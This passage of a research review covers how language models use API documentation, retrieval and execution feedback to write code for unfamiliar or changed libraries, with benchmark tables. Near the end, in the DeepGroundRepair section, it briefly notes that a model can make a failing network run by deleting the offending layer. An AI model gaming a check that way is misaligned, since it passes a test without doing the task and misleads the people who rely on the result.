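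Adding the signature to the examples helped more with changed APIs than with new ones for all six models, by 5.5 to 11.7 points. The choice of libraries may partly explain this pattern. SciPy, a long-established scientific computing library, supplied 66 of the 168 changed APIs, and the models had probably seen a lot of older SciPy code. Testing more models on the same APIs wouldn't rule this out.

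A short description of an API change can be enough for a model to choose the new function but not to call it correctly, and adding the documentation helps with both. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) first gave models only a description of an API update. On average, about 75% of the answers used the updated API and 43% ran. When they added the API's documentation, 93% used the updated API and 66% ran.

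### Testing with fresh examples

NovelAPIBench has a milder form of the problem that affects Chen and colleagues' main experiment. GPT-5-mini had access to the usage examples when it wrote the tasks, so a task could resemble the examples later given to the model under test. In 85% of the tasks, the reference solution used the same set of named arguments as one of the examples.

Liu and colleagues therefore generated a second set of examples that had not been used to write or filter the tasks. They could not produce a valid new example for 25 APIs, which left 1,617 tasks. The share of tasks with matching named arguments fell to 68%.

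With the fresh examples, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 61.0%, down from 67.8% with the original examples on the same tasks. Part of the original advantage evidently came from the original examples' resemblance to the tasks. The model still scored 16.5 points higher with the fresh examples than with the name and signature, and 10.6 points higher than with the source code. GPT-5-mini wrote the tasks and both sets of examples, so some similarity of style probably remains, and examples by an unrelated author might help less.

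In the rerun on changed APIs, fresh examples scored 8.0 points below the name and signature, which the original examples had roughly matched. Adding the signature to the fresh examples raised the score by 15.0 points. The signature is therefore the safer choice for a changed API if the prompt doesn't have room for both it and examples.

Examples that the tasks were not drawn from helped in NovelAPIBench but hurt most models on the Ivy tasks. One possible reason is the number of examples. NovelAPIBench supplies two or three for most APIs, so a model can see which arguments vary. Scoring may also matter. Chen and colleagues' tasks specify the expected result, so code that copies a value from an example is likely to fail, while Liu and colleagues check the call to the API but not the program's final output. Ivy also takes many of its function names from familiar array libraries, so the models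 may have had less need for an example. Neither study varied these factors separately, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

### What this means for people who write documentation

Chen and colleagues advise library developers to pay attention to the quality and variety of their code examples. Liu and colleagues recommend pairing runnable examples with an explicit signature and marking what has changed. Together, these recommendations imply that a function with several modes, such as `conv1d_transpose`, should have an example of each mode, and that a new parameter should appear in at least one example as well as in the signature. Running the examples automatically before each release would catch wrong names before a model copies them.

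Prose documentation helps when it contains information that the code does not. Arman and Molybog (2026) tested this with three small programs in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*. In one, a function checked access rules in the order supplied and returned the first match. The intended policy was to apply rules by priority, with refusals overriding permissions of equal priority, but this was only in the written description. A small Gemini model was asked to add a function that followed the policy. It failed all three attempts without the description and succeeded in all three with it. The other two programs gave the same result. Descriptions that only restated readable code made no difference.

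Completeness mattered much more than length. In another test, the model had to report five settings that appeared only in the description. It reported all five correctly with either a 38-word or a 664-word description, but only three when the description left out the other two. These tests are small and artificial, but they suggest that a short, complete entry is better than a long, incomplete one.

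Existing documentation often has such gaps. In *Automating API Documentation from Crowdsourced Knowledge*, Kou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to collect facts about 48 Java, Android, Kotlin and TensorFlow APIs from Stack Overflow answers. On average, 34.4% of the facts in the resulting documents were missing from the official documentation. A private library has no public forum, but its users' questions to colleagues could serve the same purpose.

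Better documentation will help less when a model already knows the API or can read the code. Arman and Molybog also gave coding agents real bug reports from ten software projects. When the agents could open the source files, neither compact descriptions nor retrieved context improved their results. Calling an unfamiliar library is a different task from fixing a file, and in NovelAPIBench, adding examples to the signature and source code still raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score from 58.1% to 71.1%. The gains are smaller for newer models and familiar web services. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tested models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash on tasks for Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Relevant documentation raised scores by 7.0 points overall and helped most when the API was new to the model.

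## Why models still fail with the right documentation in front of them

Poor search results only partly explain why models struggle with unfamiliar libraries. Zhang and colleagues gave each model the target documentation, which contained specifications but no usage examples, and told it that the list of APIs was complete. The table shows pass@1 for the five models they tested this way.

| Model | NumbaEval, unaided | NumbaEval, target documentation | NdonnxEval, unaided | NdonnxEval, target documentation |
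|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 8.1% | 13.1% | 15.9% | 30.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 10.6% | 18.0% | 20.4% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 16.0% | 25.0% | 23.4% | 52.6% |
| LLaMA3.1-70B | 35.9% | 44.2% | 28.0% | 48.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | 30.0% | 39.0% | 27.2% | 37.9% |

On NumbaEval, the documentation added only 5 to 9 points, and every model still failed more than half the time. The gains on NdonnxEval were larger, up to 29 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. With documentation, that small model beat DeepSeek-V3 there by almost 15 points, so a model's size is a poor predictor of how well it uses documentation.

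For LLaMA3.1-70B on NumbaEval, the documentation raised pass@1 by 8.3 points but pass@5 by only 2.8, from 59.3% to 62.1%. The model mostly became more reliable at tasks it could already solve in some attempts, and it solved few new ones.

All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher. But documentation doesn't guarantee success for recent models either. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests models on FORM, a specialised algebra language used by particle physicists. On one set of tasks, 65.0% of the programs that GLM-5.3, the strongest general-purpose model, wrote with documentation ran, but only 5.6% matched the expected output. This strict comparison may be somewhat unfair to GLM-5.3, since knowing the conventions of the reference answers could help a model match them.

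### Having the rule and breaking it

The opening example, in which DeepSeek-Coder left out the `asarray` conversion, comes from this experiment.

Another of the model's failures involved a function that divides one array by another and returns a fallback value wherever the denominator is zero. ndonnx has a function for such choices, `where`, which takes a condition, the value to use where the condition holds, and the value to use elsewhere. The model converted both inputs correctly and divided them, then wrote two lines equivalent to these:

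```python
is_zero = ndx.where(y == 0)                    # error: two arguments missing
result = ndx.where(is_zero, fallback, ratio)   # correct form
```

The first `where` is unnecessary because the comparison `y == 0` already produces the true and false values that the second line needs. The model probably didn't misread the signature, since it used the function correctly one line later. The mistake may come from NumPy, whose `where` also accepts a condition alone and then returns the positions where the condition holds. Even in NumPy, those positions would be the wrong input for the second line.

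Zhang and colleagues also measured how the three smaller models used the library across all tasks:

| Average of three models | NdonnxEval, unaided | NdonnxEval, target documentation | NumbaEval, unaided | NumbaEval, target documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required APIs that the solution used | 21% | 47% | 26% | 53% |
| Library calls to functions that don't exist | 26% | 2% | 8% | 2% |
| Library calls that violate a signature | 5% | 3% | 1% | 3% |

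The documentation almost eliminated invented functions. The bigger remaining problem was omission. The models used only about half of the APIs in a list they had been told was complete. Some omissions are harmless, such as writing `x * gain` instead of calling `multiply`. But on NumbaEval, 64% to 71% of the solutions written with target documentation stopped with an error. Invented functions and signature violations are probably too rare to explain most of those crashes, so the likelier causes are missing steps and wrong types, as in the `asarray` example.

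### One call or several

Zhang and colleagues asked for whole functions that combine several APIs, and supplied only specifications. Chen and colleagues, who got large gains from retrieved documentation, used tasks that needed only one call each and documentation that included usage examples. These differences may explain why the results seem to conflict.

The number of calls matters because errors accumulate. At 90% accuracy per call, as in the earlier calculation, a model would complete only about half of typical NumbaEval programs. The same arithmetic also works backwards. If a model passes a share s of tasks that need n calls each, its implied success rate per call is

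p = s^(1/n)

With target documentation, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B passed 25.0% of NumbaEval, where programs average 6.73 calls, and 52.6% of NdonnxEval, where they average 4.56. These pass rates imply per-call success rates of 81% and 87%, respectively. For LLaMA3.1-8B, the implied rates are 74% and 77%. The per-call rates are fairly similar across the two benchmarks even though Qwen's pass rates differ by a factor of two, so much of the gap between the benchmarks could come from program length.

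This calculation treats the calls as independent, which may be wrong in either direction. If a model finds some tasks easy throughout and others hard throughout, it will complete more whole programs than the formula predicts. If the steps interfere with one another, it will complete fewer. Fang, He and colleagues (2026), in *CodeWalk*, tested the formula on a different kind of task, repairing one, two or three bugs in the same project:

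| Model | One bug | Two bugs, predicted | Two bugs, observed | Three bugs, predicted | Three bugs, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.5% | 19% | 17.5% | 8% | 6.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 82.0% | 67% | 61.5% | 55% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 100% | 86.5% | 100% | 78.6% |

The formula works well for the weakest model but overestimates the success of the other two. The bugs share files, so a fix for one can interfere with another, and the model has to work out several causes from one combined list of failing tests. GPT-5.6-Sol repaired every bug when each was presented alone, but failed about a fifth of the tasks that combined three. Fang and colleagues did not test library calls, but those also depend on one another, because one call's output is often the next one's input. A strong model's accuracy on single calls could therefore overstate its accuracy on whole programs.

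The surrounding code can cause failures even when only one API is unfamiliar. When Liu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B all four components of the documentation in NovelAPIBench, it passed 86.0% of the easy tasks, 66.9% of the medium ones and 44.4% of the hard ones. In a sample of APIs with a task at each level, the reference solutions had median lengths of 3, 7 and 15 lines. The documentation was equally complete at every level, so the decline must come from the difficulty of fitting the call into a longer program.

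### Adding examples or source code

Since usage examples were the most useful part of the documentation in NovelAPIBench, their absence might explain the poor results on NumbaEval. Zhang and colleagues tried two other prompts relevant to this explanation. One included the four most similar tasks, with their solutions, retrieved from a collection that the same model had generated. The other added the source code of the required APIs to their specifications. The table shows pass@1.

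| In the prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, NumbaEval | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, NdonnxEval | LLaMA3.1-8B, NumbaEval | LLaMA3.1-8B, NdonnxEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 16.0% | 23.4% | 8.1% | 15.9% |
| Target specifications | 25.0% | 52.6% | 13.1% | 30.4% |
| Retrieved usage examples | 31.0% | 41.9% | 17.2% | 22.1% |
| Target specifications and source code | 5.1% | 53.3% | 5.1% | 29.8% |

On NumbaEval, the examples beat the specifications for both models, even though the specifications covered exactly the right APIs and the examples were only the closest matches the search program found. A complete example shows the routine steps of a GPU program and their order, which separate function specifications don't.

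The specifications worked better on NdonnxEval. A model that already knows NumPy may mainly need the right ndonnx names, and the specifications listed all of them.

Missing examples therefore explain the failures only partly, at best. Even with examples, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B failed more than two-thirds of its attempts on NumbaEval. Its pass@5 was lower with examples (46.8%) than with specifications (50.5%), so the examples made its answers more consistent without widening the range of tasks it could solve. Zhang and colleagues did not test target specifications together with examples, a combination that did well on the single-API tasks of NovelAPIBench.

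Source code made little difference on NdonnxEval, but on NumbaEval it lowered both models' scores below their unaided levels. With source code, 10% of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's programs ran without an error, compared with 36% with the specifications alone. The length of the code may be one reason. In NovelAPIBench, where source code helped, the median implementation had 26 lines, and Liu and colleagues left out any longer than 12,000 characters. The internals of numba-cuda deal with compiling code and controlling the processor, so they may also show a model a style of programming that users of the library should not copy.

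### Retrieved entries and supplied entries

In practice, nobody knows in advance which APIs a task needs, so the model has to work with search results. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of this on their 1,670 single-API tasks. They sorted the documentation into five fields, such as data science and deep learning, with 130 to 668 APIs in each. They then split it into overlapping pieces of up to 512 words, and used an embedding search to select the five best matches for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's prompt.

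| Content of each entry | Pass@1, supplied directly | Pass@1, retrieved | Tasks where the search found the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and signature | 43.0% | 25.6% | 62.0% |
| Usage examples | 67.2% | 44.8% | 77.9% |
| Name, signature and examples | 69.5% | 49.4% | 76.6% |
| All four components | 71.4% | 51.0% | 77.4% |

With all four components, the model's pass rate was 20.4 points lower with retrieved documentation than with the right entry supplied. About 13 of these points came from failed searches. On the 378 tasks where the search missed the target, the model passed 1.9%, compared with 60.1% when it had the right entry. The other 7 points came from tasks where the search succeeded. On those, the model passed 65.3% with the retrieved pieces and 74.7% with the complete entry.

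The search succeeded on slightly different tasks with each kind of entry, so for a fairer comparison, Liu and colleagues selected 960 tasks where it found the target with each of four kinds of entry. On these tasks, accuracy was 6.4 points lower than with directly supplied documentation when the entries had all four components, 6.6 points lower with the signature and examples, and 3.9 points lower with the signature alone. It was unchanged with the signature and behaviour description.

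One reason for the loss is that a search counted as successful if it returned any piece of the right entry. A long entry can span several pieces, so the model might get the description but not the examples. A developer could avoid this by returning the whole entry whenever any piece matches.

The other retrieved pieces may also distract the model. A signature is short enough to fit in one piece, so distraction is the more likely cause of the 3.9-point loss. But most entries with a signature and description would also fit in one piece, and they showed no loss, so distraction doesn't seem to have a consistent effect.

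Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that the effect of irrelevant entries varies between models. Their plain search missed most of the required APIs. Given its results, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B did worse than with no documentation, dropping from 20.4% to 15.0% on NdonnxEval and from 10.6% to 8.1% on NumbaEval. With the same search, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B improved from 23.4% to 28.4% on NdonnxEval and barely changed on NumbaEval.

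### When the model remembers an older version

If an API has changed since a model's training, the documentation in the prompt contradicts what the model learned. *When LLMs Lag Behind* examines this conflict using 270 updates, all released after December 2023, to Python libraries such as NumPy, SciPy and Pandas. Of the updates, 45 deprecate or remove a function and recommend a replacement, 128 change an existing function, and 97 add a new one. The 11 models it tests, including CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-4o mini, were almost certainly trained on data from before the updates.

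The researchers asked each model for a short program demonstrating the updated API. GPT-5-mini judged whether the program used the update at least in part. If it did, the researchers ran it with the library release that introduced the change. The 66% of programs that ran, given earlier for models with full documentation, is therefore a share of the 93% that used the update, or roughly 62% of all answers. The test doesn't check the output, so the share of correct programs could be lower.

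When answers used the update, the code ran on average 77% of the time for replacement functions, 64% for new functions and 58% for changed ones. The researchers suggest that changed functions are hardest because habits learned from the old version interfere. The averages are weak evidence for this, since CodeLlama-13B accounts for nearly all of the difference between new and changed functions. Only 14% of its programs for changed functions ran, and without it the averages for new and changed functions are both about 63%. New functions have no earlier version to remember, so something else must cause many of the failures.

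Models sometimes use an older API even when they have the documentation for a newer one. NumPy 2.0 introduced `unique_values`, which returns the distinct values in an array. GPT-4o mini had the documentation for this function but called the older `unique` instead. Across all models, 195 of the 2,970 answers did not use the update properly even with the best prompts. In 42% of these, the model ignored the update. In another 16% it used only the old API, and in 12% it mixed old and new.

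Another 781 answers used the update but crashed. Wrong parameters caused 27% of these crashes, and false assumptions about how the API behaves caused 16%. Some of the wrong parameters may be left over from old signatures. Almost half of the crashes were unrelated to the update, and many of those were syntax errors. Larger models were generally better at adopting updates, but their programs did not consistently run more often.

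The researchers tried two remedies that need no extra information. Asking the model to reason through the documentation before writing code raised the share of programs that ran only from 66% to 68%. When they also asked it to check its answer, the share rose to 74%. The model reread its code, without running it, to check that the old function was gone, every argument was documented, and the code was valid Python. It had to rewrite any answer that failed. Together, the two remedies added 11 percentage points for new functions and 10 for changed ones, but only 2 for replacements.

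### How well newer models know library versions

Newer models have a milder form of the same weakness. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 29 releases of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. The tasks included filling in a missing call in real code, naming a function from its description and reproducing a signature from memory. An API counted as stable if it stayed the same across all the releases covered, and as evolving if it was added, removed or given a different signature. The table gives the average scores of the best model from each family, plus GPT-5.5.

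| Model | Stable APIs | Evolving APIs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 |

These are among the most widely used Python libraries, so the scores are probably much higher than they would be for a private library. Even so, every model did worse on evolving APIs, and the gap was widest for the latest releases. Larger Qwen3.5 models scored higher overall than smaller ones, but their accuracy declined across releases at about the same rate.

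Stating the required version in the prompt made no measurable difference. Describing the needed function without naming it improved the choice of API by 10 to 20 points. The models could evidently use information about a function, but a version number alone did not help them recall how the library worked in that release. This is a reason to include the installed version's documentation in the prompt, not just its number.

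Cipollone and colleagues tested the models without tools or extended reasoning. When they allowed reasoning for three of the models on PyTorch, scores rose, but the gap between stable and evolving APIs still widened from release to release. They scored names and parameters without running the code, so the results don't show how many complete programs would work. *When LLMs Lag Behind* reports that leading models solved 48% to 51% of the tasks on GitChameleon 2.0, a 2025 benchmark that runs code against specified library versions.

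Models also have trouble writing code that matches the library versions they choose themselves. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) had models state a version for every library they imported. A static check, which analyses code without running it, found the code compatible with the stated versions in only 20% to 63% of cases. GPT-5.4 had the highest compatibility rate.

These mistakes can be hard to detect. When the models in *LibEvoBench* chose the wrong API, they often chose a real function that exists in most versions of the same library. Code that calls such a function may run without error, and the model has no sign that its knowledge is out of date. As Cipollone and colleagues point out, a coding assistant that consults documentation only when it notices a gap in its knowledge would not look anything up in these cases.

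## When to look things up, and how running the code corrects it

Searching the documentation before every call would avoid that problem. But a search can return the wrong entry, and many requests don't involve the library. In both cases, the extra text can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

### When documentation makes the code worse

Zhang and colleagues tested requests unrelated to the library, using HumanEval and MBPP, two widely used sets of short Python problems. They searched the numba-cuda documentation for every problem, as a coding assistant might if it couldn't identify which requests needed the company's library. The table shows pass@1.

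| Model | HumanEval, no documentation | HumanEval, numba-cuda entries | MBPP, no documentation | MBPP, numba-cuda entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 85.4% | 59.0% | 82.1% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 71.9% | 47.1% | 66.5% | 42.8% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 64.8% | 46.6% | 70.0% | 57.5% |

One HumanEval problem is to check whether a dictionary's keys are all lower-case or all upper-case strings, which takes a few lines of plain Python. The search returned `to_device`, which copies data to the GPU, and LLaMA3.1-8B wrote a GPU program that failed every test. Crashes like this probably explain most of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's drop in accuracy on HumanEval, where the share of its programs that ran without an error fell from 98.3% to 70.8%.

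Entries from ndonnx, whose functions look more like ordinary Python, lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's accuracy less, and the model scored 69.2% on HumanEval with them. CAPIR, a more elaborate search that splits the request and reranks the results, did not reliably help. With the numba-cuda entries it retrieved, the model scored only 53.2% on HumanEval, although it did better on MBPP than with the plain search. This test is deliberately harsh, and an assistant that first checked whether a request involved the library would avoid most of the harm.

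Documentation can also do harm when the task needs the library. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) introduces CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 short Python tasks for Amazon and Microsoft cloud services. Each task supplies the imports, a client object and a comment describing the next step, and stops just before the API call. A call is valid if its name and arguments fit the API's signature. The test doesn't run the code, so a call with a wrong value can still pass.

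Jain and colleagues estimated how familiar each API was to the models by counting how often it occurs in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. They classed APIs with at most 10 occurrences as low-frequency, 11 to 100 as medium-frequency and more than 100 as high-frequency. Unaided, GPT-4o wrote valid calls for 93.7% of the tasks with high-frequency APIs and 38.6% of those with low-frequency APIs.

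They then simulated a mediocre search that returned a single entry, which was correct half of the time. With this search before every call, GPT-4o's score on rare APIs rose to 47.9%, but its score on common APIs fell by 39 points to 54.6%. On medium-frequency APIs it scored 53.3%. All three scores are close to the search's 50% success rate, which suggests that GPT-4o mostly called whatever API the entry described, even when it would have chosen the right one without the search.

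The weaker StarCoder2-3B also lost accuracy on common APIs with retrieved documentation, and it matched its unaided score on them only when the search found the right entry more than 80% of the time. The web-API retriever described earlier ranked the right endpoint first for 75.7% of its tasks, so even a good search could fall short of 80%.

### Two triggers for a search

Jain and colleagues' remedy is to search only when the model probably doesn't know the API. The model first writes the call without documentation, and a program then applies two checks:

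```text
draft = the model's call, written without documentation
name  = the API that the draft calls

if name is not in the index of real APIs:   search
else if confidence(name) < 0.8:             search
else:                                       keep the draft

after a search: add the entry to the prompt and write the call again
```

The program measures confidence as the lowest probability the model gave to any token in the API's name. Using the minimum makes sense because a single wrong token makes the whole name wrong. If a name has three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.62, the average of 0.85 would pass the threshold, but the minimum of 0.62 does not. The program then searches, using the draft as the query.

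The table shows the share of valid calls over all tasks, with the same simulated search.

| Model | Never search | Always search | Search when triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma-7B | 46.9% | 53.9% | 63.3% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 53.7% | 58.4% | 63.3% |
| Granite-Code-20B | 59.5% | 57.4% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 61.6% | 60.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4o | 66.4% | 51.4% | 74.6% |

GPT-4o scored 8.2 points higher when checks decided whether to search than when it never searched. The checks triggered a search for 50.6% of its calls to rare APIs but only 3.4% of its calls to common ones. It scored 55.4% on rare APIs, higher than with constant searching, probably because the program kept correct drafts that an incorrect documentation entry would have made wrong.

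The index check alone is a weaker safeguard. With StarCoder2-3B, it removed the harm to common APIs, but accuracy on rare ones was 36.0%, compared with 46.1% when the model always searched. The check catches only invented names, which accounted for 53% of GPT-4o's unaided failures on rare APIs. Another 34% were calls to the right API with wrong arguments, and 13% were calls to a real but unsuitable API. The confidence check can catch some of these other errors, but it covers only the name, so it misses a wrong argument when the model is confident about the API's name. An outdated function that still exists could pass both checks for the same reason.

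### When constant searching pays

Whether to search before every call depends on how many of the calls are rare. Let s be the share of rare calls, g the points that searching gains on them, and l the points it loses on common calls. Leaving out the medium group, constant searching helps if

s × g > (1 − s) × l, which means s > l / (g + l)

For StarCoder2-3B with the 50% search, accuracy on rare APIs rose from 11.6% to 46.1%, so g = 34.5. On common APIs it fell from 84.4% to 67.3%, so l = 17.1. The threshold is 17.1 / 51.6, or about 33%. If more than about a third of the calls are to rare APIs, this model is more accurate when it always searches than when it never searches.

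For GPT-4o with the same search, g is 9.4 and l is 39.0, so the threshold is about 81%. The stronger model is right more often without the search, so the search can turn more correct answers into wrong ones. A project built mainly on a private library might exceed that share, but ordinary cloud programming probably wouldn't.

The reported averages imply that about 43% of CloudAPIBench's tasks involve rare APIs, so the 8.2-point gain from selective searching would be smaller in a project that mostly uses common ones. But selective searching improved GPT-4o's score in all three groups, so it should help that model whatever the share of rare APIs. DeepSeek-Coder-33B lost 3.4 points on common APIs and gained 20.6 on rare ones, so in a project that mixes the two, its overall score would rise only if more than about 14% of the tasks involved rare APIs.

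### Training models to search for themselves

The two triggers are rules outside the model, whereas earlier researchers trained models to start a search on their own. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a Wikipedia search and a question-answering system.

They first showed GPT-J a few examples and had it insert possible tool calls into ordinary web text. A program ran each call and kept it only if the result made the following text easier to predict. For each call, the program computed the model's loss over the next five tokens, that is, the negative logarithm of the probability given to each token, with weights that fall from 1/3 for the first to 1/15 for the fifth. It kept the call if

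L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where L⁺ is the loss when the model sees the call and its result. L⁻ is the smaller of two other losses, one with no call at all and one with the call but no result. The threshold τ sets how useful a call must be.

One of Schick and colleagues' examples is a sentence in which 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test. The inserted call divides 400 by 1,400 and returns 0.29. Suppose the model gives the token "29" a probability of 0.05 with no call, 0.06 with the call alone and 0.80 with the result, and the other tokens don't change. The difference in loss on that token is ln(0.80/0.06) = 2.59, which becomes 0.86 when multiplied by the token's weight of 1/3. The program would keep this call at a threshold of τ = 0.5 and discard it at τ = 1. Raising τ greatly reduces the training data, with 3,680 texts containing a useful calculator call at 0.5, 994 at 1 and 138 at 2.

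Schick and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-J on the texts with the surviving calls in place. When the fine-tuned model writes a call, the program pauses it, runs the tool, inserts the result and resumes generation. On three sets of statements with a missing fact, Toolformer beat the best version of GPT-J without tools by 5.2 to 18.6 points. It called the question-answering system for 98.1% of the statements, but this overstates how often it would do so by default, because the researchers started a call whenever the marker for one was among the ten most probable next tokens, even if it wasn't the most probable.

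*ToolCoder* (2023), by Kechi Zhang and colleagues, applied the idea to library code. They had ChatGPT add search steps to existing Python code, then fine-tuned code models on the result. Each step contained a query for the needed function and the name that the search should return. When the fine-tuned model reaches an API call, it can write a query, wait for the search program's suggestion and then continue writing the code. ToolCoder relied on ChatGPT's judgement of where a programmer would search, whereas Toolformer's filter measured whether a call helped the model being trained.

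Developers can now give a chat model a search function without special training, in the same way as the weather lookup described earlier. Recent systems therefore also check or run the generated code and send any errors back to the model.

### Checking code against current documentation

LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models, often moves its classes between modules. In one program of about 60 lines, GPT-5.2 got three import statements wrong for this reason. In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) found at least one import error in 84 of 100 generated files that used LangChain and similar frameworks. Of the 228 errors, 41% were wrong paths to real components, 35% were missing imports, and only 12% involved invented libraries or classes.

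In their system, one language-model agent lists the libraries the task needs, and a program searches the web for their official documentation and extracts import statements and short examples. A second agent writes the code from this material. The program then compiles the code without running it and installs any missing packages. A third agent compares the imports and calls with the documentation and sends corrections back to the second until it finds no more problems or reaches a limit.

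Majdoub and colleagues compared the loop with a plain request on 300 tasks. They counted a file as correct if it compiled and met their requirements for using libraries, but they did not test what the programs did.

| Model | Correct, plain request | Correct, full loop | Library errors, plain request | Library errors, full loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81% | 85% | 168 | 104 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71% | 83% | 196 | 114 |
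| Qwen3 | 67% | 82% | 212 | 122 |
| Mistral | 64% | 78% | 302 | 137 |
| Llama 3 | 61% | 77% | 339 | 176 |

They also removed one component at a time from the loop with DeepSeek-V3. Without the documentation search, correctness fell from 83% to 75%, the largest drop. Removing the agent that checks the code lowered correctness by 5 points, and removing compilation lowered it by only 2. Documentation matters most here because the errors are mainly outdated or missing import statements, which current documentation can correct. Compiling a Python file catches syntax errors but doesn't show whether an imported class exists, so the small effect of compilation is weak evidence of how much running the code helps.

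### Running the program and repairing it

Programs that build neural networks often fail in a way that API documentation alone can't prevent. *DeepGroundRepair* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one layer produces 401,408 numbers and the next expects 25,088. Both calls follow their signatures, and the error appears only when data passes through the network. The error message points to the line where the two layers meet, but the wrong number is in an earlier line that created the second layer.

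DeepGroundRepair begins by asking the model which APIs the task needs. A program tries to import each one to check whether it exists. It looks up real names by matching words and uses an embedding search to find the nearest real API for each invented name. The model then writes a draft with the retrieved names, signatures and descriptions in its prompt.

If the draft code stops because data sizes don't match, the program records the size of the data at each step, traces the mismatch to the layer that caused it, and blanks out the suspect arguments. The model is then given the recorded sizes and fills in the blanks. Where two branches of a network must match, a small solver checks the proposed values. For other errors, the model gets one attempt to fix the code using the error message.

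Ma and colleagues tested this on 100 tasks with six open models of 3 to 27 billion parameters from the Gemma and Mistral families. Their baselines used documentation and feedback separately and together, to distinguish the effects of the two. The table shows the average share of programs that ran without an error.

| Method | TensorFlow | PyTorch | PaddlePaddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 37.8% | 17.0% | 12.2% |
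| Retrieved documentation | 36.7% | 22.7% | 8.3% |
| Plain request, one repair from the error message | 51.2% | 26.5% | 19.5% |
| Retrieved documentation, one repair | 49.0% | 31.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepGroundRepair | 58.2% | 41.2% | 31.5% |

A single repair added 7 to 13 points with every library, whether or not the model had documentation. Documentation from an ordinary search helped only with PyTorch and slightly lowered results with the other two libraries. That search used the whole task description as its query, and in one example it found only one of the six APIs needed.

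Documentation helped more when the search started from the model's own list of APIs. When Ma and colleagues removed this step from the full system for two of the models, Gemma-12B and Mistral-14B, the share of programs that ran fell from 34.5% to 18.0% with PaddlePaddle, the least widely used of the three libraries, and from 59.0% to 53.5% with TensorFlow. It rose by two points with PyTorch. When they instead removed information about data sizes from the repair step, the share fell by 12.5 to 17.5 points with all three libraries.

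These figures measure only whether a program ran. A model can make a network run by deleting the layer that causes the error. Ma and colleagues check for this only crudely, by comparing the number of lines before and after the repair.

*BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* (Hellin, Jang and colleagues, 2026) scored language models' answers to 514 questions about digital models of buildings. The language models had to answer by writing Python with the IfcOpenShell library. GLM 4.7 answered 19.1% of the questions correctly when it could write and run only one program per question, and 56.0% when it could run code, read the output and write more. Adding a documentation search to this loop raised its score by 0.6 points, a difference chance could easily explain. Documentation raised the weaker GLM 4.5 Air's score by 4.9 points, from 25.7% to 30.6%.

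Part of the large gain from running code comes from seeing what is in the file, rather than from using the API correctly. The width of a door may be stored under `Width`, `NominalWidth` or the German `Breite`, and the model has to look at the file to find out which. IfcOpenShell is also an established library that GLM 4.7 had probably seen in training, so the result doesn't mean that a capable model can do without documentation for a private library.

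### Keeping what earlier runs revealed

In all these systems, the model starts each task afresh and may repeat a mistake that it corrected an hour earlier. MemCoder, the system in Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Execution*, stores the results of earlier runs and adds them to later prompts without changing the model's weights. It keeps three kinds of record:

- for each API, the latest working code that used it and a short guideline drawn from past errors
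- for each pair of APIs where one passes data to the other, working code for the combination and a guideline
- for each past task, the code that passed, or a note on why the attempt failed

For a new task, the system retrieves documentation, adds the records for the retrieved APIs and up to two similar past tasks, and has the model write a solution. It then runs the solution on the task's tests and saves the code if it passes. If it fails, a language model decides which APIs the code misused and rewrites their guidelines.

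The system ranks past tasks by how similar they are to the new one and by how often they have helped:

score = similarity × (passes + 1) / (passes + failures + 2)

A record with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.45 if the system has never reused it, 0.81 after eight passes and no failures, and 0.20 after one pass and six failures.

One stored guideline, written after a failed run, covers the missing `asarray` conversion from this report's opening example. On a later task, the model left out the conversion when it had only the documentation, but included it when it also had the guideline.

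Li and colleagues tested five models on NdonnxEval and NumbaEval with three search methods. Adding the memory raised pass@1 by 18.4 points on average. For the two largest models, the results can be set beside scores with the target documentation:

| In the prompt | GLM-4-Plus, NdonnxEval | GLM-4-Plus, NumbaEval | Qwen3-32B, NdonnxEval | Qwen3-32B, NumbaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 34.9% | 52.4% | 24.3% | 52.9% |
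| Target documentation | 56.2% | 56.7% | 51.5% | 53.5% |
| Documentation retrieved by CAPIR | 33.1% | 54.0% | 32.5% | 54.5% |
| The same, with memory | 69.2% | 66.8% | 62.7% | 65.8% |

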